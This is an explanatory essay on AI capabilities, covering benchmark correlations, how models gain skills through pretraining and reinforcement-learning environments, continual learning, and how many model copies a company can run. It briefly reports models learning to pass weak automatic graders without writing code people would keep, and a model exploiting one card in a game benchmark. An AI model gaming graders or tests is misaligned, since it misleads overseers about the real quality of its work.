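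The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. So there may be narrower abilities below the general one, as there seem to be in people, though 19 models are too few to show how many.

Other studies have found one, two or three factors. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in which models researchers test and to benchmark sets that cover too little of what models could be asked to do.

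### People and models on the same scale

A general factor in AI scores describes how models differ from one another. No single scale can also describe how models differ from people, because average people do better than models on some tasks and far worse on others. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles that are hard for models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, skilled people without the relevant training score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Experts in the field score about 81%, and the best model had reached about 95% by the summer of 2026.

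An extension of Epoch's index from that summer therefore uses four scales, one for each ability. Every model gets a rating on each scale, as does each of nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions, and a computer searches for the ratings and proportions that best fit the known benchmark scores. The developers named the scales after seeing which benchmarks grouped together.

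| Scale | Typical tests | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hard mathematics | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long programming and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | Reading and general knowledge | Unknown, as nobody had run these tests on the newest models |

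The four scales predict scores left out of the fitting much better than one scale does, but they are not four natural kinds of ability. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions the runs split between two different sets of scales. The developers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, and in those four, average people still ranked above the best models on fluid intelligence.

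A separate study in *Nature* similarly gave each model a profile of several abilities and used it to predict whether the model would succeed at new tasks, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

A single index score can rank AI models against each other fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how close they are to replacing a human expert. A model whose overall score matches that of experts might know far more science than any of them but reason worse than they do about unfamiliar puzzles.

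### Deep or contingent

Burnham offers two explanations for why AI scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because developers work to improve all the abilities for customers who want models that can do everything.

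AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep one, because training on ordinary web text soon let them beat specialised systems at many separate language tasks.

Burnham takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Companies' heavy spending on training tasks built for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, since nobody would need to buy legal training tasks if programming practice also improved legal work. But a company might buy such tasks because they help with many things at once, so the spending is not conclusive evidence.

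Correlations between AI abilities can't settle the question either, because most studies pool models from different years, and newer models tend to be more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Pooling children of different ages creates a similar problem. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age.

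Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of two parts. The first is a time trend that all benchmarks share, with a variance of 4. The second is the model's own strength or weakness in that skill, which is unrelated to its other skills and has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 5, of which 4 is shared, so any two benchmarks correlate at 4/5, or 0.8.

With 12 benchmarks, the first component would explain about 82% of the variance, close to the 79% in Zhu's data. But models released on the same date would have the same trend value and differ only in their separate skills. Their scores on different benchmarks would therefore be uncorrelated, and the first component would explain about 8% of the variance.

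This example describes a contingent world, in which developers work on every skill each year and no skill helps any other. A deep world could produce exactly the same 0.8 if the shared part were a single ability that grew over time, so nobody could use the pooled scores to tell which world produced them.

### What is left after removing date or size

One way to reduce the problem is to estimate what a typical model of a given date would score on each benchmark, subtract that from the actual scores, and analyse the differences. A model then counts as good at mathematics only if it scores higher than expected for its date. Krakauer and Zhu both did this. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the number of weights in each model instead of its date and looked at 19 reasoning and language tasks.

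| Study | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The general pattern weakened in all three studies, but much of it remained, so the example with zero correlation among models of the same date is too extreme. Models that beat expectations on one benchmark tend to beat them on others.

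It is less certain how much of the pattern comes from dates. Zhu estimates the drop at 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. With one entry per model instead of one per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points.

Zhu also compared one factor with several by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. On the four benchmarks based on professional or agentic tasks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, and it disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Still, it suggests that models have real strengths and weaknesses that a single score doesn't capture. The professional and agentic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, so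 Zhu found no sign of a distinct ability to do economically useful work.

Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In his statistical model that takes size into account, the dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But it split in almost the same way when he ignored size and only rescaled the scores to allow for floor and ceiling effects, so the split seems to result more from the rescaling than from size. His simpler comparison, in the table, is better evidence that size matters, though it leaves a moderate correlation that size doesn't explain.

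Controlling for release date still doesn't separate a deep world from a contingent one, because companies also differ in how much they can spend. A rich company can buy more training data for every skill, so its model can outscore a poorer company's model released the same month on all of them. If differences in budget add a shared variance of 1 to every score, and each separate skill also has a variance of 1, scores on any two skills will correlate at 0.5 across models released on the same date, even without any common ability.

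Adjusting for release date can also err in the other direction, making a deep world look contingent. If every leading company had about the same general ability at any given time, nearly all the variation in that ability would be between dates, and the adjustment would remove it. Zhu makes the related point that the part of the scores that follows release date includes real progress.

### Tests that could separate them

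Burnham suggests finding a benchmark for an unusual skill that no model has been trained on, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. They should in a deep world, because a more capable model would be better at nearly everything. In a contingent world, there would be no reason to expect a skill that no developer has worked on to improve with the rest. Ideally, the comparison would use models with similar release dates and budgets, so that a shared trend couldn't explain the match.

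The test is hard for outsiders to run because they don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do poorly also tend to attract more attention than others, which could make abilities look less connected than they are. A developer could run a more direct experiment by giving one of two identical models extra training in a single skill and then testing both on everything else.

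Epoch AI has since built something close to Burnham's test. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model has to find the single best move in each. Epoch keeps the game's name secret so that developers can't prepare for it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have got better at the puzzles even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. It also reports that on a test of rebuilding large programs from scratch, models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones.

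Both results give some support to the deep world, because models improved in areas where there was no obvious effort to improve them. But they don't show how widely such improvements spread. Skill at one board game could help with another without helping with chemistry, and someone who can program well in one language has already learned most of what they need for the next. Neither result compares models from the same date.

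Results from a second game are more mixed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure card-based board game with 21 objectives several times while taking notes. In early tests, the models hardly improved with practice and stayed well below an expert human. Then GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped, partly because it found a way to exploit one powerful card, as the best human player had done. Epoch banned the card and reran the leading models, which now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

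That is hard to reconcile with a strictly contingent world, since few developers would build training tasks for this game. But developers do train models to work through long tasks and keep notes, and the game requires both. Epoch AI plots each model's score against the score its capabilities index would predict. This is the right kind of comparison, but the models on the plot come from different dates.

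As of August 2026, Epoch AI still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question. Zhu controlled for the models' dates but used well-known benchmarks, while Epoch used unusual tasks but pooled models of different dates. No study seems to have both controlled for dates and used unusual tasks.

AI performance most likely depends on both a common ability and separate skills. The results on unfamiliar games and rare programming languages are hard to explain if every skill is separate, but Claude's profile is too uneven for a single ability to explain easily. Forecasts depend heavily on how strong the common ability is. If it is strong, success in mathematics and programming is a good reason to expect progress in fields that developers have barely worked on.

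If most of the gains are contingent, progress could still be fast and broad. Burnham doubts there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train models on, given the data and computing power. But someone would have to pay for each improvement, so progress would slow if investment did. It would also come last to specialised work with few customers or little usable data, even if models already far surpassed human experts elsewhere.

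## How one system comes to have many skills

Developers could give one AI system many skills in at least three ways. They could find a compact learning method that lets the system pick up any skill by itself, as people seem to. They could train it on such a broad range of material that it also improves at things nobody trained it to do. Or they could add skills one at a time, with separate data and tests for each. Both broad training and separate additions have contributed to the skills of today's models, but researchers disagree about how much each contributes. They also disagree about whether a compact learning method exists.

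### The case for a simple core

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a method exists and that large language models don't have it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a fairly uniform learner. It has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and they start out knowing nothing in particular.
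2. Even if that is wrong, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is small.
3. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
4. Yet this one design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.
5. So there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that somebody could one day program.
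6. Language models lack it, and developers make up for this with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

Byrnes points out that no AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Very few people have done that either, and none did it alone. In the last step of his argument, he expects that language models will never do this, whatever developers add to them. This is more of an assertion than a conclusion, since he says he won't defend it in the essay.

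Suppose a manufacturer wants AI to take over part of its industrial design. Byrnes thinks neither people nor AI will have to do research and development to adapt it to the task. Economists who see AI as a normal technology expect people to do a lot of that work. People who expect language models to become AGI tend to agree that the work is necessary, but think AI will eventually do it. Byrnes compares the AI he expects to humans. The world has 8 billion copies of basically one brain design, and a copy that wants to do industrial design "can just figure it out". Similarly, someone who sits down at the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without a research project.

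The human genome is too small to store anything like a trained AI model. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which takes 2 bits to store, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that is 5 terabytes, nearly 7,000 times as much. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good things to reward, and that the learning itself happens within each lifetime.

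But the program that trains a language model is far shorter than the genome, and almost everything the model knows is in its trained weights. One reader replied to Byrnes that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to get this far. The small genome shows that a short recipe can produce general intelligence, but not that the recipe has to be very different from the ones developers already use.

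A short recipe can also include useful assumptions about the world. In an early 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that language models start from random weights, while the brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. People then add years of experience. In a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but others took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects in it. The first group had relied on knowing that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. Evolution may have supplied part of that knowledge, but people learn what keys do from experience.

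### How much people learn from how little

The strongest evidence for Byrnes's view is how little data people need. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even ten trillion tokens would be about 50,000 times the human amount. The other things people see and hear probably explain little of this difference, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else.

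This comparison somewhat understates how efficiently models learn, because a person learns one profession from 200 million words, while a model's training text covers nearly all professions. If that text held the equivalent of 1,000 professions, a rough guess is that models would still train on 50 to 500 times as many words per profession as a person takes in.

Bigger models learn more from each token, so perhaps the brain does so well because it is big. The usual scaling formula leaves little room for that explanation. In the version from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, a model's prediction error is

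L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a computing budget between size and data in the best way, the A term comes out at 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the B term. An infinitely large model would have no A term at all, so the B term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without making the total error any worse. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

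Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that humans must be on a different curve. Nobody has tested the formula at anything close to infinite size, but it would have to be very wrong for size alone to close the gap. So there is probably a better way to learn than the current one, though it may not be simple or close to being discovered.

### Schooling, culture and specialisation

People rarely figure out a profession by themselves. An industrial designer usually needs years of study, with teachers and textbooks that explain what earlier designers learned. A machine might get through the same material much faster, but somebody still had to write it.

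The farming and rockets step is weaker for a similar reason. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and have farmed for about 12,000, so people with the same brain design went most of that time without inventing farming. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives much of the credit to people's ability to copy one another accurately, which lets knowledge build up over generations. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises his view that the unit of adaptive intelligence is the "collective brain" rather than the individual mind.

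Byrnes gives a good counterexample to the idea that human learners only absorb what others already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without exposure to a grammatical language created one from scratch, Nicaraguan Sign Language. But it took a community of them to do it, so the example supports both the view that each brain has a powerful learning method and the view that learners need other people.

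People also specialise. The same brain design can produce a surgeon or a tax lawyer, but almost nobody is both. Byrnes accepts that his future AI wouldn't start out knowing everything. If asked about cryptocurrency, it might have to study for a day, but it would then understand the subject better than any human expert. That makes the system general in what it can learn, but the human example doesn't show whether one copy could have the skills of every profession at once.

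Byrnes argues that a much better method could exist even though nobody has found it. He admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points out that wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could both have come years earlier. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has solved despite a $1 million prize, but that might still have an elegant solution.

An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The problem had been open since 1859, which fits his point well enough. The proof fits less well with his belief that imitating human text gives AI "a natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge, because no human knew how to prove the hypothesis. If the system behind the proof was developed from a language model, as most leading AI is, that ceiling is either much higher than he thought or doesn't exist.

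According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees that DNA contains learning algorithms but says that developers are trying to build useful things, not animals. A language model could be a worse learner than a person and still end up with more skills if its developers can keep supplying training material.

### What carries over from broad training

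Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, is the best evidence that a model can acquire skills as a by-product. Amodei told Patel that the first GPT model trained on a narrow collection of literary text and did not predict other kinds of text well. Developers started to see generalisation only with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could continue the pattern by roughly fitting a line to the numbers, without having seen that exact problem before.

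OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, new abilities kept appearing even though developers did more or less the same thing each time. Since then, companies have put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang as saying that "we used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale", but that developers now "put in the work to unlock each one".

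Reed argues that text stopped being enough because, for most kinds of work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. A model trained on articles about the card game Dominion learns to write convincing strategy advice without necessarily learning to win. Programming is the main exception, because code on the internet is the work itself. Reed probably overstates the difference between learning from advice and learning from the work, since advice can help a model that already knows how to plan, and the best models have recently done well at an obscure card game in Epoch AI's tests. Still, the difference helps explain why models got so much better at programming than at other work.

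Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path as pretraining. Developers began with narrow tasks such as mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many others, so he expects the gains to spread more widely. He also told Patel that "we already see substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements.

Published experiments on smaller open models have had mixed results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 existing models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model also improved in other areas, but when it learned by imitating worked solutions,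 it often got worse in those areas. The failure to transfer may therefore be partly due to the training method rather than the subject.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of reasoning. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science after reinforcement learning on other subjects. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed practice on those tasks to improve much. The reason seems to be that pretraining text contains plenty of the first group and little of the second. If that holds for larger models, reinforcement learning in mathematics mostly helps a model use what it has already read about, and fields with little written about them gain least.

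Progress in computer use also suggests that practice at coding doesn't make models better at all checkable tasks. A program can check whether a model has ordered the right item or filed a form, just as it can check code. Yet in June 2026, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another essay by Patel, described progress in computer use as much slower than in coding and mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because using a computer also requires good vision, and an hour of video takes up around a million tokens. Models did still improve at computer use, and Amodei recalled that scores on the OSWorld benchmark had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year.

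### Building skills one environment at a time

A reinforcement-learning environment is a practice ground for a model. It consists of a task, a place to work on it, and a grader that decides how well the attempt went. For programming, a developer can build one as follows:

1. Take a software project and remove a feature, or pick one that is missing.
2. Put the project in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that can be reset and duplicated.
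3. Write tests that pass only if the feature works.
4. Have the model try to add the feature hundreds or thousands of times, each in its own identical container.
5. Score every attempt with the tests, and adjust the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely.

A common way to do the last step is to compare each attempt with the average for its group. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts score +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. The training program then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

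A model therefore needs some chance of success before practice can help. If one attempt in 10,000 works, a batch of 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of including any successes. Patel says this is why companies also need so many examples from human experts, who demonstrate tasks, explain their reasoning and write rubrics for grading work that no simple test can check. He estimates that each skill requires hundreds of experts or more. The data companies Mercor and Surge have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

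The grader is often the weakest part. Reed notes that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. A model trained against such a grader can get better at passing tests without improving as much at writing code that people want to keep.

Environments also take time to build. According to Reed, Mechanize, a company that sells them, describes each one as a week's work for a single engineer, who finds something a frontier model gets wrong and builds an environment for practicing it. Assuming that week costs $10,000, a thousand environments would cost $10 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. Patel reports that the industry supplying expert data and environments already earns billions of dollars a year.

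There are two explanations for why companies pay to train models on so many separate skills. Patel asked Amodei why whole companies work on teaching models to use Slack if AI that can learn on the fly is already emerging. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said the aim is to train on a wide enough range of tasks that the model generalises, as GPT-2 did from web text, rather than to teach it every skill. The other explanation is that the training is profitable. Patel compares a model to a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, who could work on only one project at a time, but a trained model can repay the cost over billions of sessions.

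Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, asks how far developers can get just by putting an enormous number of things into the training data. They can probably get a long way, because much office work consists of tasks that many customers need done. Customers would struggle to tell a model that has practised nearly everything they ask for from one that can learn anything, until one of them asked for something new.

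Some skills are also very hard to practise in this way. A thousand copies of a model can't all practise checking out on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, and as AI gets better at programming, it can build more of them. Patel thinks this could soon solve the problem of teaching AI to use computers. But nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to see which speech won it, and a new business may take years to succeed or fail. Reed adds that for many tasks the necessary data don't exist until somebody does the work. A better learning method would not help with that, because it would still need data to learn from.

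### Learning on the job

People get around this problem by learning as they work. The AI equivalent is continual learning, in which a system's weights keep changing after its release as it gains experience. Today's models mostly don't do this. They can learn a lot within a session from the text in front of them (the context), but the next session starts from the same point.

Patel treats models' inability to learn on the job as the main obstacle to replacing workers. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he guessed that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. Models could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person because he couldn't get a model to improve over time and learn his preferences. He isn't satisfied with having the model leave notes for its next session, which he compares to teaching the saxophone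 by letting one beginner try it, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another beginner.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also thinks something basic is missing. Models "generalize dramatically worse than people", he told Patel in November 2025. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that AI was returning to an "age of research" after several years in which scaling had been enough. He pictured a future system as a brilliant and eager teenager who doesn't yet know much. Its developers would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn on the job. Amodei's geniuses, by contrast, start with most of their expertise.

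Amodei replies that a long enough context may be a substitute. A person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, but a model can take them all in at the start of a job. He told Patel that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not one of the main complaints about Anthropic's programming agent. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory of the project, more complete than anything most workplaces have.

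Patel estimates how much memory a model would need to hold a worker's experience in its context, using Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta that needs 320 kilobytes of working memory per token. At 2,000 words an hour, eight hours a day, an employee takes in about 2 million words in 125 working days, or six months. Counting each word as one token, as Patel does, those words would need 640 gigabytes, which is expensive but feasible. If the system must also process video, at a million tokens per hour, the same 1,000 hours would need 320 terabytes. Newer designs use much less memory, so these figures are too high for 2026, but video still needs far more memory than text.

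Llama's training compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. That is about 0.075 bits per token, roughly 35 million times less than the model's working memory uses per token. Patel thinks this compression helps with learning as well as storage, because someone who gets better at a job remembers the few lessons that matter and forgets most of what was said.

Patel describes one idea researchers have for moving lessons from the context into the weights, called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without the session is the student. The student attempts a task, and at each word the training program nudges its prediction towards the teacher's. This needs no grader, and it gives feedback on every word instead of a single score at the end.

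More speculatively, a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, can probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game when each gets two hours of play, because it simulates dozens of games for each real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

By mid-2026, at least one product had a limited form of continual learning. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns which suggestions people accept from more than 400 million requests a day. But it doesn't learn separately for each user. Patel knew of no released system that updated its weights to do so, since one user's work doesn't provide enough data for current methods. He found it wasteful that companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for customers and that this experience does almost nothing to improve the models.

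Amodei said early in 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Patel sketches a system for the end of 2027 that would work alongside someone for a week and then, if the person approves, absorb what it learned. Reed doubts that AI researchers confined to a datacenter, however capable, could perfect such a system, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. This is more a reason to expect research and deployment to go together than a reason to expect failure, since AI companies already have customers with an enormous range of problems.

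### The cost of the next skill

These accounts of where skills come from imply very different costs. Suppose adding a skill to a model takes 200 environments at $10,000 each, or $2 million. If skills have to be added one at a time and training on one doesn't improve the others, a thousand skills cost $2 billion. The companies could afford that, but they would choose skills by the number of buyers. A $2 million skill costs 20 cents a use if it is used 10 million times, but $4,000 per person if only 500 specialists need it, and they may find it cheaper to carry on without AI.

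With transfer, each skill makes the next one cheaper. If each skill costs 10% less than the one before, the twentieth costs about $270,000, and the total for any number of skills never passes $20 million, the limit of the sum $2 million + $1.8 million + $1.62 million and so on. Even a modest but steady saving would greatly change the forecast. The experiments on mathematics and code suggest that the saving is real but uneven, and larger for subjects that people have written more about. A steady fall in the cost of each new skill would be some of the best evidence for transfer, but AI companies rarely publish that figure.

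If Byrnes is right about a simple core, adding a skill would cost developers nothing extra. The user would pay for the computing the system needs to study, perhaps a day's worth, and a rare skill would cost little more than a common one. A language model with good continual learning could come close to this without any new theory of the brain. It would still gain experience slowly in work where results take time, such as laboratory experiments, just as a new employee does.

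## One model copied many times, or many different systems

When a developer improves an AI model, every copy of that model improves, but other developers' models may not. How far one breakthrough spreads therefore depends on whether "one AI system" means a single file of weights, a whole economy of competing agents, or something in between.

### Four meanings of "a single system"

| Meaning | What it includes | Who gains when one model improves |
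|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | A single trained model and all its copies | Everyone who uses it |
| One product | Several models behind one interface, with a router that picks one for each request | Customers whose requests go to that model |
| One company's fleet | Many agents under one owner, possibly running different models | The owner, wherever it uses that model |
| A network with many owners | Agents from different companies that trade or share work | The model's owner, and others if they buy its services |

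Most current frontier products are built around one or a few large models, either as a single product or as a fleet. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router that sent easy requests to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Anthropic's research tool, as the company described it in June 2025, was a small fleet in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 split a question among helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Programmers can also send requests directly to a single model.

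Networks with many owners are at an earlier stage. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) cites two "embryonic glimpses" of them: OpenClaw, an open-source platform for building agents, and Moltbook, a social network where agents interact.

One set of weights can also contain specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing component sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, so the model uses only some of its weights, the active parameters, to process that token. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes an early translation system with thousands of experts, which came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning, though no one had assigned them these roles. The system still counts as one model because its developers trained all the experts together and can copy them as one file.

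The single-system picture fits one set of weights best, but it also works for a product or fleet whose models share most of their training. It poorly describes a network with many owners, because nobody can copy the whole network and no single training run improves all of it.

### How many copies a company can run

A rough formula gives the number of copies that a company's chips can support:

Copies = C / (2 × N × s)

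- C is the computing power available, in arithmetic operations per second.
- N is the number of active parameters.
- s is the speed of each copy, in tokens per second.

The 2 is there because, for each token, the chip multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total.

Suppose a company's computers can perform 10^20 operations a second, its model has 10^11 (100 billion) active parameters, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. At two operations per active parameter per token, each copy needs 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 operations a second, so the company can run 10^7, or ten million, copies.

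That is a realistic amount of computing power for one company. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could use about 10^25 operations a day to run models, or 1.2 × 10^20 a second. The estimate assumed that OpenAI ran them on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at 5% to 30% of the chips' top speed. It may be somewhat low, because it put OpenAI's total stock at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 1.7 million for 2025.

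A copy isn't the same as a worker, so Epoch AI made a separate estimate of how many people's work the chips could do. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted this into workers in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives 80 million workers.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens. A full day's work would take it 800,000 to 8 million, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

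Epoch AI combined the two to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A copy in the ten-million example produces 4.3 million tokens if it runs all day, so on those software tasks it would do the daily work of half a person to five people. Epoch AI's figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

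Memory often runs out before computing power does. Each copy needs its own working memory for its context, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 32 gigabytes. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could supply the 10^20 operations a second in the example. Together they have 8 million gigabytes of memory, which could hold 250,000 such contexts, far fewer than ten million, even if the weights took up no space. Newer models use less memory per token, but agents use longer contexts.

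Long contexts slow the copies down as well. To write one token, a chip has to read the weights and the copy's cache from memory. Many copies can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own cache, so the chip spends more time waiting for memory as contexts get longer. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on context length. That is enough to run 10 million to 400 million copies at 50 tokens a second each.

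Agents are especially demanding because they repeatedly reread a long record of their own work. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reported that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The agents were mostly rereading text they had already seen.

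Better memory and software can also make the number of copies grow faster than the formula predicts. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold.

For these reasons, a newer estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in AI chips. The result, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents running at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Li and Bye expect that the frontier agents alone could work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today. These figures cover the whole world's new chips, so a company with a tenth of them could run about 3 to 17 million frontier agents.

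AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, more boldly predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people. The forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency.

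Amodei's "millions of copies" is therefore a reasonable figure for a large AI company, but how much the millionth copy adds is much harder to estimate.

### Why a million copies are not a million experts

Unlike a million human experts, who went to different schools and made different mistakes, a million copies of a model were all trained on the same text. If one copy learned something wrong from it, the others probably did too.

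Suppose five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such judges, the figure is 98%. If the judges always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many judges there are.

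Copies of a model share some of their errors, but not all. Suppose five copies always give the same answer to 60% of the questions and answer the other 40% independently. If each copy is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question, their majority vote is right about 75% of the time. Adding more copies could not raise this above 82%, because extra votes don't help on questions where every copy gives the same answer.

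Using models from different companies only partly protects against shared mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

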